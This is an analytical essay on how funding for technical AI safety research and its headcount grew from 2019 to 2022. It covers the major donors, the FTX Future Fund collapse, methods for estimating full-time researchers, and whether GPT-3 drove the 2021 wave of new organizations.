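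Technical grants rose fastest when Open Philanthropy had the fewest people to make them, which suggests that a lack of staff did not hold spending down. Large grants need much less staff time per dollar, and in 2022 Redwood's grant and the deep learning program made up more than half of the technical total. Other teams also helped, especially the one that paid for training. Open Philanthropy made 47 AI grants of all kinds that year, compared with 107 in the previous seven years combined.

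The staff shortage probably affected which projects got money more than how much was given overall. A busy grantmaker can renew a large grant or back a founder that colleagues already know, but has less time to look for unknown academics or check what old grants achieved. Cotra said in 2023 that she hadn't had time to open a general application form or get to know professors who might take up safety research. She thought that with more staff, technical giving could easily double or more.

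There may not have been enough good projects to justify that. Favaloro, who later built up a second technical grants team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending, but said the organization had been somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready projects it found when it looked for ones it was missing. Favaloro was describing a later period, but Berger gave a similar explanation for the years up to 2022. The shortage of grantmakers and the shortage of projects are hard to separate, since grantmakers with time to spare can encourage people to start new projects.

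### When the rise began

The first increase in technical funding came before GPT-3. Most of the $12 million for 2020 went to MIRI, Ought and Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship, and Open Philanthropy had awarded all three grants by May, when the GPT-3 paper came out. The database shows no rapid increase in spending afterward. Good Ventures lists two AI grants among 20 grants from October and November 2020. Both went to the Center for a New American Security for policy work, totaling $141,000.

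Large technical grants resumed in January and February 2021, with awards to CHAI and several robustness projects. Karnofsky counted these among Open Philanthropy's achievements for 2020, so they were decided on earlier than their database dates suggest. The CHAI grant renewed support that Open Philanthropy had provided since CHAI opened in 2016. Counting it toward 2020 would put technical funding at about $23 million that year and $16 million in 2021, and the rise would seem to begin a year earlier. The choice of year makes little difference when the grants are spread over their terms.

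The doctoral fellowship is a useful comparison because it began before GPT-3 and kept the same purpose afterward. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.3 million in both 2019 and 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $1.84 million in 2022. In 2021, 397 people applied and only four became fellows, so the drop wasn't due to a lack of applicants. This suggests that GPT-3 didn't make Open Philanthropy eager to spend more on every kind of technical safety work, since it could easily have spent more on this program.

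The new kinds of grants appeared in the second half of 2021. They included Redwood's and the call for alignment proposals. Another, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment*, was $425,800 in October for Ethan Perez to hire four engineers to study misaligned language models. In 2022 about half of the technical money went to groups that had started, or had begun alignment work, since GPT-3 came out. ChatGPT's release can't have caused this growth, because less than 2% of the year's AI money came in December, after the release.

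The steep part of the rise therefore began about a year after GPT-3. That delay is about what we would expect if Open Philanthropy had to wait for people to start organizations it could fund, and too long if it decided to spend more as soon as it saw the model. GPT-3 could have increased Open Philanthropy's spending by encouraging some of those people and giving them models to work on, even if it didn't change any grantmaker's mind about the risk.

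Open Philanthropy's growing budget may also explain the growth in its technical AI safety grants. It recommended over $200 million in grants across all causes in 2020, over $400 million in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022. Technical AI safety made up about 6% of the total in 2020 and about 7% in 2021 and 2022. Because this share barely changed, most of the growth in dollars would have happened if Open Philanthropy had expanded all its grantmaking at the same rate. The new safety groups may still have mattered, because without them some of the extra money might have gone to other causes or stayed unspent.

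## Other donors and the boom in technology and crypto wealth

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants grew about as fast as the rest of its giving, and the same may be true of the field's other donors. Most had made their fortunes in software or cryptocurrency, both of which rose sharply in value between mid-2020 and late 2021. The table shows the main sources of funding outside Open Philanthropy, in millions of dollars.

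| Source | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | 5.7 | 19.6 | 22.4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, all causes | 1.4 | at least 2.6 | about 9 |
| Two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| FTX Future Fund, AI safety only, to August | 0 | 0 | 32 |

The table omits the largest gift, about $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, because little of it had paid for AI safety work by the end of 2022. It also omits Jaan Tallinn's and FTX's investments in Anthropic.

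### Jaan Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund

Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and evaluates grant applications. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to another nonprofit. Longterm Wiki lists totals of $1.9 million for 2019 and $31.7 million for 2023. In its figures, the largest dollar increase before ChatGPT's release came in 2021.

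Much of this money went to other causes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $53 million since 2019, including $30 million in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022, less than half of the $49.6 million total for those years.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, often to one person who wants to retrain or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. The fund spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over the 16 months from January 2022, or about $9 million a year. The fund approved half of the applications that passed a first screening, so a small project with a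 reasonable plan had a good chance of getting money.

These funds overlapped. The Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *July 2021*, and about 40% of its 2022 money came from Open Philanthropy. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked on Open Philanthropy's call for alignment proposals. Because the funds were not independent, growth at several of them at once is weaker evidence of a widespread change of mind.

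### The gifts to MIRI

In May 2021 MIRI, the theory institute in Berkeley, announced the largest donation in its history. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it 3,001 MKR, a token used to govern a lending system on the Ethereum network, and MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, had given MIRI 1,050 ether, the network's currency, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled more than three times what MIRI had spent in 2019.

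Both donors had supported MIRI before GPT-3. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), Buterin contributed to its 2017 fundraiser, and the anonymous investor gave about $1 million in ether that year. The investor's second gift was 15 times as large.

The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the donation a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Lists of donations by year include the whole sum in 2021, though MIRI could spend at most a sixth of it that year.

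### Buterin's $665 million

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute came from joke currencies. The creators of several of them, including Shiba Inu, had sent huge quantities of their coins to his public wallet as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell. At their peak the coins were nominally worth about $13 billion. In May 2021 he began selling them and giving them away.

The institute had received $482,000 in contributions in 2020. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces its tax filings, shows $670.5 million for 2021. But a gift like this is valued at the market price of the coins on the day, and nobody can sell that many coins at that price. The institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and its accounts for 2022 show another $150.8 million in investment losses. It lost about 41% of its 2021 contributions this way before it could spend them.

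Most of the rest left the Future of Life Institute in 2022, when it granted $372.7 million to other charitable organizations, according to its accounts, though the recipients may not have spent it. The institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) features five grants totaling $3.7 million, about 1% of the amount granted that year, and the largest was for preserving the genetic material of endangered species. The institute had only $5.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024, yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025 and covered the shortfall in income from what its *Finances* page describes as an endowment. Related organizations therefore probably hold much of Buterin's money.

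Some of the money reached AI safety quickly. In 2022 the institute announced eight doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow in AI existential safety, under a program named after Buterin. According to its annual report, it spent $4.4 million on its own activities that year, which also covered nuclear risk, a podcast and a contest to imagine good futures. Counting the full $665 million as AI safety spending in 2021 would overstate the field's growth, showing a more than tenfold increase in a year when hardly any of the money had been used to pay researchers.

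### The FTX Future Fund

Buterin's gift was larger than the amount spent from it, and the FTX Future Fund promised more money than its grantees received.

Sam Bankman-Fried and three colleagues at his companies financed the FTX Future Fund, and Nick Beckstead, who had left Open Philanthropy, ran it. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle manage $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It wanted to find out whether it could make grants very quickly. It gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and its staff usually decided on their recommendations within 72 hours. A three-week open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund approved 69.

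By the end of June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, but they totaled only $20 million, less than the fund gave to either effective altruism or protection against pandemics and other catastrophes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the AI safety total had reached about $32 million by August. The largest example it gives is $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Another $1.5 million went to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory, and $250,000 went to AI Impacts for a survey of machine learning researchers.

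The $32 million is the total of the grants the fund had listed, and recipients may not have received all of it. Redwood never received the $6.6 million it had been awarded. The larger promise of $100 million to $1 billion a year proved even less reliable, but for nine months it gave people a reason to start projects and plan for growth.

### After the collapse

Beckstead and the rest of the team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022).

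Grantees who had already been paid faced the risk of having to return the money. Bankman-Fried's customers had lost their savings, and the lawyers running the bankrupt company could try to recover what it had given away. Payments made after about 11 August, within three months of the bankruptcy, were most at risk, and recipients had to return many of them. The lawyers also looked at earlier payments. In October 2023 they sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). They had until November 2024 to sue, so for two years a cautious grantee might have been afraid to spend its grant.

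The Alignment Research Center had decided to give up its $1.25 million but said it might reconsider if FTX's customers and creditors unexpectedly got all their money back. Fortune (2025) reported that the bankruptcy estate sent $1.2 billion to customers with smaller claims in February 2025, the first of payments that could total $16.5 billion.

Other donors replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million in November 2022, the same amount as the FTX grant. It also invited other affected grantees to apply for help, in Bastian Stern's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The smaller groups now depended more on Open Philanthropy. Until November, if it turned them down, they could still hope for money from a fund that had different staff and preferred to decide quickly.

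### How much the field spent

Two estimates of spending on reducing AI risk, both from around the time of GPT-3, are often used as a starting point. 80,000 Hours calculated a figure of $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put the 2020 figure at between $10 million and $50 million.

The $40 million figure came from Open Philanthropy's grants database, where technical safety grants amounted to only about $8 million that year. The rest was probably for policy work, particularly the large Georgetown grant. The $40 million total is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the growth of technical research.

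A rough total for technical work can be put together from Open Philanthropy's technical grants and the sources in the table above, assuming that half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave went to AI safety. In millions of dollars:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount in the year of the gift | 16 | 58 | 95 |
| Long grants and gifts spread over their terms | 15 | 38 | 89 |

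The second row is closer to what researchers could spend. Its 2022 figure could easily be wrong by $10 million, because some of the FTX money was for policy or never arrived. If only half of the FTX money arrived, the 2022 total would be about $73 million, still almost twice the 2021 figure.

The 2020 total is near the bottom of Ord's range. By this count, technical funding grew about sixfold from 2020 to 2022, but the 2022 total is only a little more than double the $40 million estimate for 2019.

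Neither row includes what companies spent on their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* later estimated this at about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture combined, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It guessed the size of each team and multiplied it by roughly twice the typical salary, to cover benefits, offices and computing. Including company spending would probably make the growth in dollars look larger, since Anthropic and Conjecture did not exist in 2020, but nobody has good figures for the earlier years.

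### Were donors more worried or just richer?

Donors had more to give. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that people had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna and from the founders of FTX. Asana, one of the two companies behind Moskovitz's fortune, went public in September 2020, and its share price rose about fivefold by November 2021. FTX's founders became billionaires in about two years.

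Charities unrelated to AI benefited too. The Giving Block, a company that handles cryptocurrency donations, reported a sixteenfold increase in these donations in 2021, according to Crypto News Australia's *Crypto Donations Up 16x in 2021, ETH Beats BTC as Most Donated*. Within the same few days, Buterin gave 1,050 ether to MIRI, more than twelve times as much to GiveWell, which recommends mostly global health charities, and about $1 billion in Shiba Inu coins to COVID relief in India.

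GPT-3 and the boom came at nearly the same time, so the dates alone can't separate their effects on giving. How donors divided their money is more informative. Donors who had only become richer should have given more to every cause, while those alarmed by GPT-3 should have given a larger share to AI. There is little sign of a rush toward AI. The share of Open Philanthropy's giving that went to technical AI safety stayed at 6% or 7%, and Buterin spread his gifts over many causes. AI received about 15% of the Future Fund's first $132 million, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

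Growing wealth does not easily explain donations in 2022. Cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell sharply that year, and Open Philanthropy lost almost half its available assets, yet both its technical grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total increased. Donors may have been carrying out plans they had made when they were richer, or the new organizations may by then have given them better things to fund. GPT-3 could have had its largest effect on funding in the second way.

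The announcements of these gifts give little evidence that GPT-3 motivated the donors. MIRI's does not mention it. The Future Fund traced its money to a plan Bankman-Fried had made at 20, years before GPT-3, to earn as much as possible and give it away. But MIRI and the fund's staff wrote these announcements, and donors do not always tell recipients why they give. In its annual report, the Future of Life Institute credits ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and Gato with bringing general AI "into sharp focus" in 2022. The report mentions GPT-3 only as an example of the general-purpose systems that the institute wanted European law to cover. The institute had been pressing for this since August 2021, so GPT-3 influenced its work, whether or not it influenced Buterin.

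## How many people worked on technical AI safety, 2019 to 2022

By the rough totals above, donors gave about six times as much for technical AI safety in 2022 as in 2020. The number of people doing the work grew more slowly, probably about threefold. That growth is hard to measure because nobody kept a reliable list of people as they joined, and published estimates for 2022 alone range from 100 to about 300 people.

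Most of these estimates are meant to be in full-time equivalents, or FTEs. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

### The published estimates

Until 2022, most of the figures were mentioned in passing in work on other topics. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018. To Leech's knowledge, 37 of them worked on safety full time. Leech also cited a yearly review of the field that covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019.

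The count of 37 is probably too low for the whole field. It leaves out anyone who didn't post on the site, and MIRI had kept most of its new results private since 2018. The count of 110 may be too high, because not everyone who publishes a safety paper works on safety full-time.

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collects several other figures. Vox reported that about 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020. A 2022 LessWrong post put the number at about 150. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote on Twitter that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. He later raised this to 300, saying the earlier figure was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. His figure of 100 is therefore better evidence for 2021 than for 2022.

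State of AI (2021), an annual report on the industry, counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven leading organizations. The count covered only long-term alignment work, not safety research on nearer-term problems. A year later, State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimated that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers and compared this with the earlier figure. Much of the apparent tripling probably comes from a change in who was counted. Estimates from 2022 for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic add up to between 55 and 90 people, so the 300 must include other kinds of safety work or people outside those labs.

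Some widely repeated numbers have no stated method, such as the figure of 100 to 200 full-time researchers in *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* (2022).

80,000 Hours published two estimates in 2022. The first, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), was about 300 people working directly on the risk, two-thirds of them (about 200) on technical research. In December, Benjamin Hilton, who worked on the estimate, raised the total to about 400 and the technical share to three-quarters, or about 300 people. Hilton attributed the change to a better estimate, not growth in the field.

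| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Leech | 37 | Full-time researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum | Personal knowledge of 94 authors |
| 2020, Vox | about 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Press report |
| October 2021, State of AI | under 100 | Long-term alignment researchers at seven organizations | Its team's own research |
| 2022, Todd | 100, later 300 | Safety researchers | Ten groups of ten, later revised |
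| 2022, LessWrong post | about 150 | Full-time technical researchers | None given |
| June 2022, *Even more early-career EAs* | 100–200 | Full-time technical researchers | None given |
| September 2022, McAleese | 277 (99–558) | Technical FTEs, including independents and some students | List of groups, with a guess for each |
| October 2022, State of AI | 300 | Safety researchers at "large AI labs" | Not explained in the launch summary |
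| December 2022, Hilton | about 300 | Technical FTEs | Average of three counts |

The counts in the table rise sixfold in two years, from 50 to 300. Part of that increase is real growth in the field, but the later counts were also more thorough and included more kinds of people.

### Adding up the groups

The more careful estimates all use roughly the same method. The researcher lists every organization known to work on AI safety, guesses how many people at each one do so full time, and adds up the guesses. In 2022 McAleese preferred to rely on the organizations' own staff pages, and after that on asking people who worked there. Where neither was enough, McAleese counted people who had written safety papers and posts, or used LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers.

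Each of the 22 entries on the technical list has a low, a middle and a high figure. The range was 10 to 20 people for Redwood Research, which did little besides technical safety work, and 5 to 60 for DeepMind.

The overall range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the low figures and all the high ones, which would be right only if McAleese had erred in the same direction on every group. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and combining them in the usual way, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, narrows the range to about 200 to 375. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between, because a mistake about the size of one university group would not affect the other estimates, but a stricter definition of safety research would lower nearly all of them.

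Hilton combined three such counts for technical work:

| Basis of the count | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organizations | 196 | 76–536 |
| An earlier list by Leech, plus a share of academic computer science | 580 | 125–1,848 |
| McAleese's list, slightly adjusted | 267 | 110–552 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three averages, which is the cube root of their product. The result is about 312, lower than the ordinary mean of 348 because a geometric mean gives less weight to one very high number. The often-quoted range of 76 to 536 applies only to the AI Watch count.

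AI Watch was a weak basis for estimates. In 2022, one reader of McAleese's post couldn't find ARC, Conjecture or several well-known researchers on AI Watch. Leech had earlier found that its raw count of 778 people included many who were inactive or worked on other risks. Hilton's three counts rely on some of the same public information, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent counts would be.

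### Who counts as a safety researcher

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland made another list at about the same time as McAleese, in their guide to the field's research, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Their figures show where people counting the same groups disagreed.

| Group | McAleese | Larsen and Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 | 11 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 12–15 |
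| CHAI | 25 | about 20 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 20–25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 30 |
| Conjecture | 10 | about 20 |
| Anthropic | 15 | about 35 technical staff |

The two estimates are nearly the same for MIRI and Redwood, small nonprofits whose researchers all worked on safety. They differ most for Anthropic, where the same people often built models and did safety research. Larsen and Lifland counted all technical staff and put question marks beside their figure. McAleese tried to count only the safety researchers, but had low confidence in the result and gave a range of 5 to 40.

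The count for OpenAI depends on which teams are included. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gives about seven people on its scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems more capable than people. That is less than a quarter of Larsen and Lifland's figure for alignment researchers at the company. Both figures could be right, because people outside that team also worked on making models follow instructions. Whether to count them depends on whether that work reduces catastrophic risk. The same post puts the whole field at 300 only "if we're counting generously".

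Universities are harder still. Leech argued that most counts were too low because they ignored academics who worked on related problems, such as making neural networks reliable or easier to interpret, without calling it AI safety in the sense used here. To estimate how much of this work was relevant, Leech proposed a formula:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that tries to make existing systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, so even a tiny relevant share adds many people.

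Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 80%, *S* and *CS* are 2% each, and *SL* is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.36%, or about 340 people, more than anyone had found by listing safety groups in 2020. Nobody knows how to measure *SL*, and doubling it doubles the estimate. Leech also assumed that such work was 80% less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, which would make the 340 people equivalent to about 70 working on it directly.

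Shlegeris, who was later at Redwood, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that research done for other purposes would seldom help with its central problems. Shlegeris guessed that the explicit safety groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. The disagreement is partly about which research will turn out to matter, so a better headcount can't settle it. The narrower definition is more useful for tracking the field's growth, because people who deliberately chose to work on AI risk are easier to identify and follow over time.

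The largest entry in the 2022 list was "Other", which McAleese put at 80 people, 29% of the total. Much of it was independent researchers, but it also included students and participants in training programs such as MATS. An earlier version of the post had used the number of people posting on the Alignment Forum, until a reader pointed out that many of them worked at MIRI, ARC, DeepMind or Conjecture and were therefore counted twice. McAleese then checked about six months of authors individually and removed those who worked at a listed group. The remaining 80 include both established researchers and people who might leave the field within a few months, so the estimate ranges from 15 to 150.

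### Two ways to reconstruct earlier years

McAleese's new list, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives each technical group's founding year and current size, but not its size in the years between. Any graph of the field's growth therefore depends on an assumption about those years, and McAleese made different assumptions in 2022 and 2025.

In the 2022 post, McAleese assumed that every group had grown by the same number of people each year, from zero at its founding to its current size. In 2025 McAleese gave every group its current size in every year since its founding. Replying to a reader, McAleese described the older rule as starting with one person instead of zero, which is more sensible. With *N* people in 2025 and a founding year *F*, this version of the steady-growth rule gives a size in year *Y* of:

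size = 1 + (*N* − 1) × (*Y* − *F*) / (2025 − *F*)

The 2025 list has Anthropic starting in 2021, with 40 people working on safety in 2025. Under the constant-size rule, the estimate for 2021 is also 40. Under the steady-growth rule, the estimate is 1 for 2021 and about 11 for 2022.

Neither figure for 2021 can be right. Anthropic started with seven founders. In October 2021 State of AI reported that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on alignment. The company had only about 50 employees the following summer, so that 42% was probably no more than about 20 people.

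Applying both rules to every group on the 2025 list gives very different histories. The last row applies the original rule, which started from zero, to the shorter list of groups and founding years in the 2022 post. (Groups that started in 2022 get their full size at once, since the formula can't give them any other.)

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, constant size | 134 | 154 | 264 | 386 |
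| 2025 list, steady growth from one | 64 | 79 | 103 | 157 |
| 2022 list, steady growth from zero | 80 | 107 | 137 | 237 |

McAleese's 2025 graphs show the field growing slowly until about 2020 and then rapidly. Under the constant-size rule, the field gains 110 people in 2021, an increase of 71%. Anthropic accounts for 40 of them, and MATS and Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, account for another 38. All three had years to grow before McAleese measured them, but the rule counts all of that growth in 2021. If the organizations are assumed to grow steadily instead, the same list gains only 24 people in 2021, or 30%, and the fastest growth comes in 2022.

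The rise therefore looks much more like a sudden response to GPT-3 under one counting rule than under the other. Under both rules, though, the field grew faster in 2021 and 2022 than in 2020.

McAleese's own 2022 estimates can be used to test the rules. Eighteen groups are named in both the 2022 and 2025 lists and have a founding year of 2022 or earlier in the latter. McAleese estimated that they had 190 people in 2022. Applied to their 2025 sizes, the constant-size rule gives 235 people for 2022, 24% too high, and the steady-growth rule gives about 105, 45% too low. New groups often hire a team in their first year, so a rule that starts each group with one person misses most of those early hires. The constant-size rule did better overall, but partly because its errors cancelled out. It gives Apart Research 30 people in 2022 instead of 4, and CHAI 10 instead of 25.

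One reader noticed that the 2025 graph showed more than 100 researchers in 2016, while the older one had shown fewer than 50. The reader suspected that each new list would find people the last one had missed, and that the current count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese answered that the new estimate included more groups and also assumed that their sizes had stayed constant, rather than grown steadily. That assumption accounts for most of the increase. For 2016, the original method gives about 25 people, while the longer 2025 list gives 33 with steady growth and 108 with constant sizes. The 2025 list may still be missing people, but the revised figure for 2016 is poor evidence of that.

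The fitted growth rates are also less informative than they look. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to each reconstruction and got annual growth of 28% from the 2022 version and 21% from the 2025 version. The 2025 rate is lower partly because the constant-size rule raises the estimates for the early years. The 2022 curve predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, but McAleese's new count was 604.

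### New groups each year

The founding years don't depend on guesses about staff, so they are a simpler measure of when the field expanded. The 2025 list has this many new technical groups in each year:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Only three groups started in the three years before GPT-3, and 23 started in 2021 and 2022. But many of the entries are individuals or university groups. Two of the three for 2020 are professors, and the third is EleutherAI. The nine for 2021 include two university groups and Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher. Without individuals and university groups, the number of new organizations still jumped, from one in 2020 to six in 2021 and eight in 2022.

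Some of the groups' start dates are doubtful. A professor's group might count as starting when the professor took the job, hired a first student or became interested in safety. In 2022 McAleese gave 2020 as a rough guess for Sam Bowman's group at New York University, but the 2025 list gives 2022. The 2025 list also gives 2023 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, although the 2022 list already included two people there.

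A list compiled in 2025 may also miss groups that had closed or moved on to other work by then. It records only three closures, all in 2024. Ought started in 2018 and had ten employees in 2022, according to Larsen and Lifland, but neither it nor Encultured AI, which started in 2022, is on the 2025 list. Such omissions make the early years look emptier than they were, because older groups have had more time to disappear. But to explain the whole rise, the list would have to be missing about 20 groups from 2017 to 2019, enough to bring those years level with 2021 and 2022.

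The 2025 list can also overstate the size of the early field. It includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety from 2018, with 20 people, who make up 15% of all technical researchers in 2019 under the constant-size rule. Leech cited the center in 2020 as an example of useful academic work outside the explicit safety groups, noting that it never mentioned alignment or general AI.

### The likely range for each year

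| Year | Likely number of technical FTEs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50–110 | Leech's 37 full-time forum authors and the 110 researchers in the yearly review |
| 2020 | 60–130 | Vox's figure of 50, and steady-growth totals of 79 and 107 |
| 2021 | 100–200 | Fewer than 100 at seven organizations, plus smaller groups and independents |
| 2022 | 200–400 | McAleese's 277 and Hilton's 300 |

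These ranges are judgments and cover only people who worked on AI safety deliberately. Including academics who worked on related problems could justify a much higher number for every year. The 2022 range leaves out the estimates of 100 to 150 because the people who made them gave no method or later revised them upward.

The growth rate is somewhat more certain than the totals, since a definition that is too broad or too narrow affects every year. The three reconstructions grow by factors of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 from 2020 to 2022. All three factors are probably too low, because the constant-size rule gives older groups too many people in 2020 if they were still growing, and the steady-growth rules give young groups too few in 2021 or 2022. The midpoints of the ranges in the table grow about threefold, which is a reasonable best guess. Comparing Vox's 50 with the later figure of 300 would suggest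 sixfold growth, which is unlikely.

In 2025, McAleese estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. If there were about 300 technical researchers in 2022, their number doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year. The 2025 figures are no more precise than the earlier ones. McAleese described each group's size as an intuitive guess from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and one reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. A more recent post, *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people work on existential risk from AI, but doesn't separate technical researchers from the rest.

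## How much of the 2021 wave was due to GPT-3?

Technical AI safety probably had about three times as many people in 2022 as in 2020, and many of them worked at organizations founded after GPT-3's release. The timing makes GPT-3 a plausible cause, but other factors may also have contributed. Technology shares and cryptocurrency rose sharply over much of the same period, OpenAI's leaders were falling out, and effective altruism had spent years recruiting people to work on AI risk.

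GPT-3 could have contributed to the 2021 wave in three ways. It could have motivated people by changing what they believed about the danger from AI, which should show up in what founders said when they started. It could have given safety researchers a system worth studying, which should show up in the experiments they ran. Or it could have set off something people were already inclined to do, above all the split at OpenAI. The best evidence for this third possibility is usually the dates.

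### Six cases, five tests

| Case | Reasons given early on | Reasons given later | Does the timing fit? | Did the work need large language models? | Were money and people already there? | GPT-3's main role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Scaling plus safety, in a team that trusted each other | The same, with more urgency about 2020 | Yes, Amodei left seven months after the paper | Yes for training models to behave well, less for interpretability | Yes, a team at OpenAI and donors who already worried about AI | Occasion and means |
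| Redwood Research | Too few places to do alignment work | The same | Weakly, it turned to alignment a year later | A fairly small one | Yes | Means |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Theory | The center still does theory | Only through the departures from OpenAI | No, except for testing models | Yes, and it needed little money | Slight occasion |
| EleutherAI | To build an open GPT-3, partly for safety research | The same | Yes, within two months | Yes | Volunteers yes, but not enough chips | Occasion, and a motive for some recruits |
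| Conjecture | Short timelines and the scaling hypothesis | Not compared | Indirectly, through EleutherAI | Yes | Mostly thanks to EleutherAI | Means and some motive |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment proposals | Older arguments about advanced AI | A growing supply of good projects | Late, 17 months after the paper | Partly, for work on truthfulness and human feedback | Yes | Means |

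GPT-3 mattered most to the 2021 wave as a means of doing research. Only ARC's theorists could have done nearly all their early work without large language models or smaller versions of them. Even so, Redwood's first project needed only one of the small models that EleutherAI had trained as practice for replicating GPT-3 and released for free.

The evidence that GPT-3 was a motive is much weaker. Conjecture is the only one of the five organizations whose founders started out thinking they might have just a few years, and one of them, Connor Leahy, had already worried in 2019 about releasing a copy of GPT-2. The clearest examples are individuals such as Andy Jones, who changed careers because of GPT-3, and Shivanshu Purohit, who came to AI safety through EleutherAI. But Jones knew of nobody else who had reacted as strongly.

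GPT-3 could have prompted the 2021 wave even though the money and people were already available. But their availability makes it less likely that GPT-3 was necessary, because donors looking for projects and researchers looking for jobs will probably find each other eventually.

### The quarrel at OpenAI

The conflict inside OpenAI explains at most part of the wave. Anthropic came out of OpenAI, and the departures also help explain when Paul Christiano left to start ARC. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's first project, and Beth Barnes, who led ARC's work on testing models, had also worked on alignment at OpenAI. But the founders of Redwood, EleutherAI and Conjecture came from elsewhere, and the conflict does little to explain why donors had more money to give them.

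The number of safety organizations also grew more sharply than the number of people working on safety, partly because many of those who went from OpenAI to Anthropic or ARC had already been doing safety work. Each move could add an organization without adding anyone to the field. Buck Shlegeris's move from MIRI to Redwood did the same.

OpenAI's safety work continued after they left. In his April 2021 answers, Christiano wrote that his old team still existed, that OpenAI now had some other similar efforts, and that he suspected more groups would do good applied alignment work in future. He seems to have thought the growth of such teams was already under way, and he had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to bring it about.

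### A generation of recruits

AI safety had already been through one burst of growth before GPT-3, and people credited it to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) described the field as having grown quickly in the three years since the book was published. The field was still tiny, though, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites that article's estimate of about $9 million in total spending for 2017.

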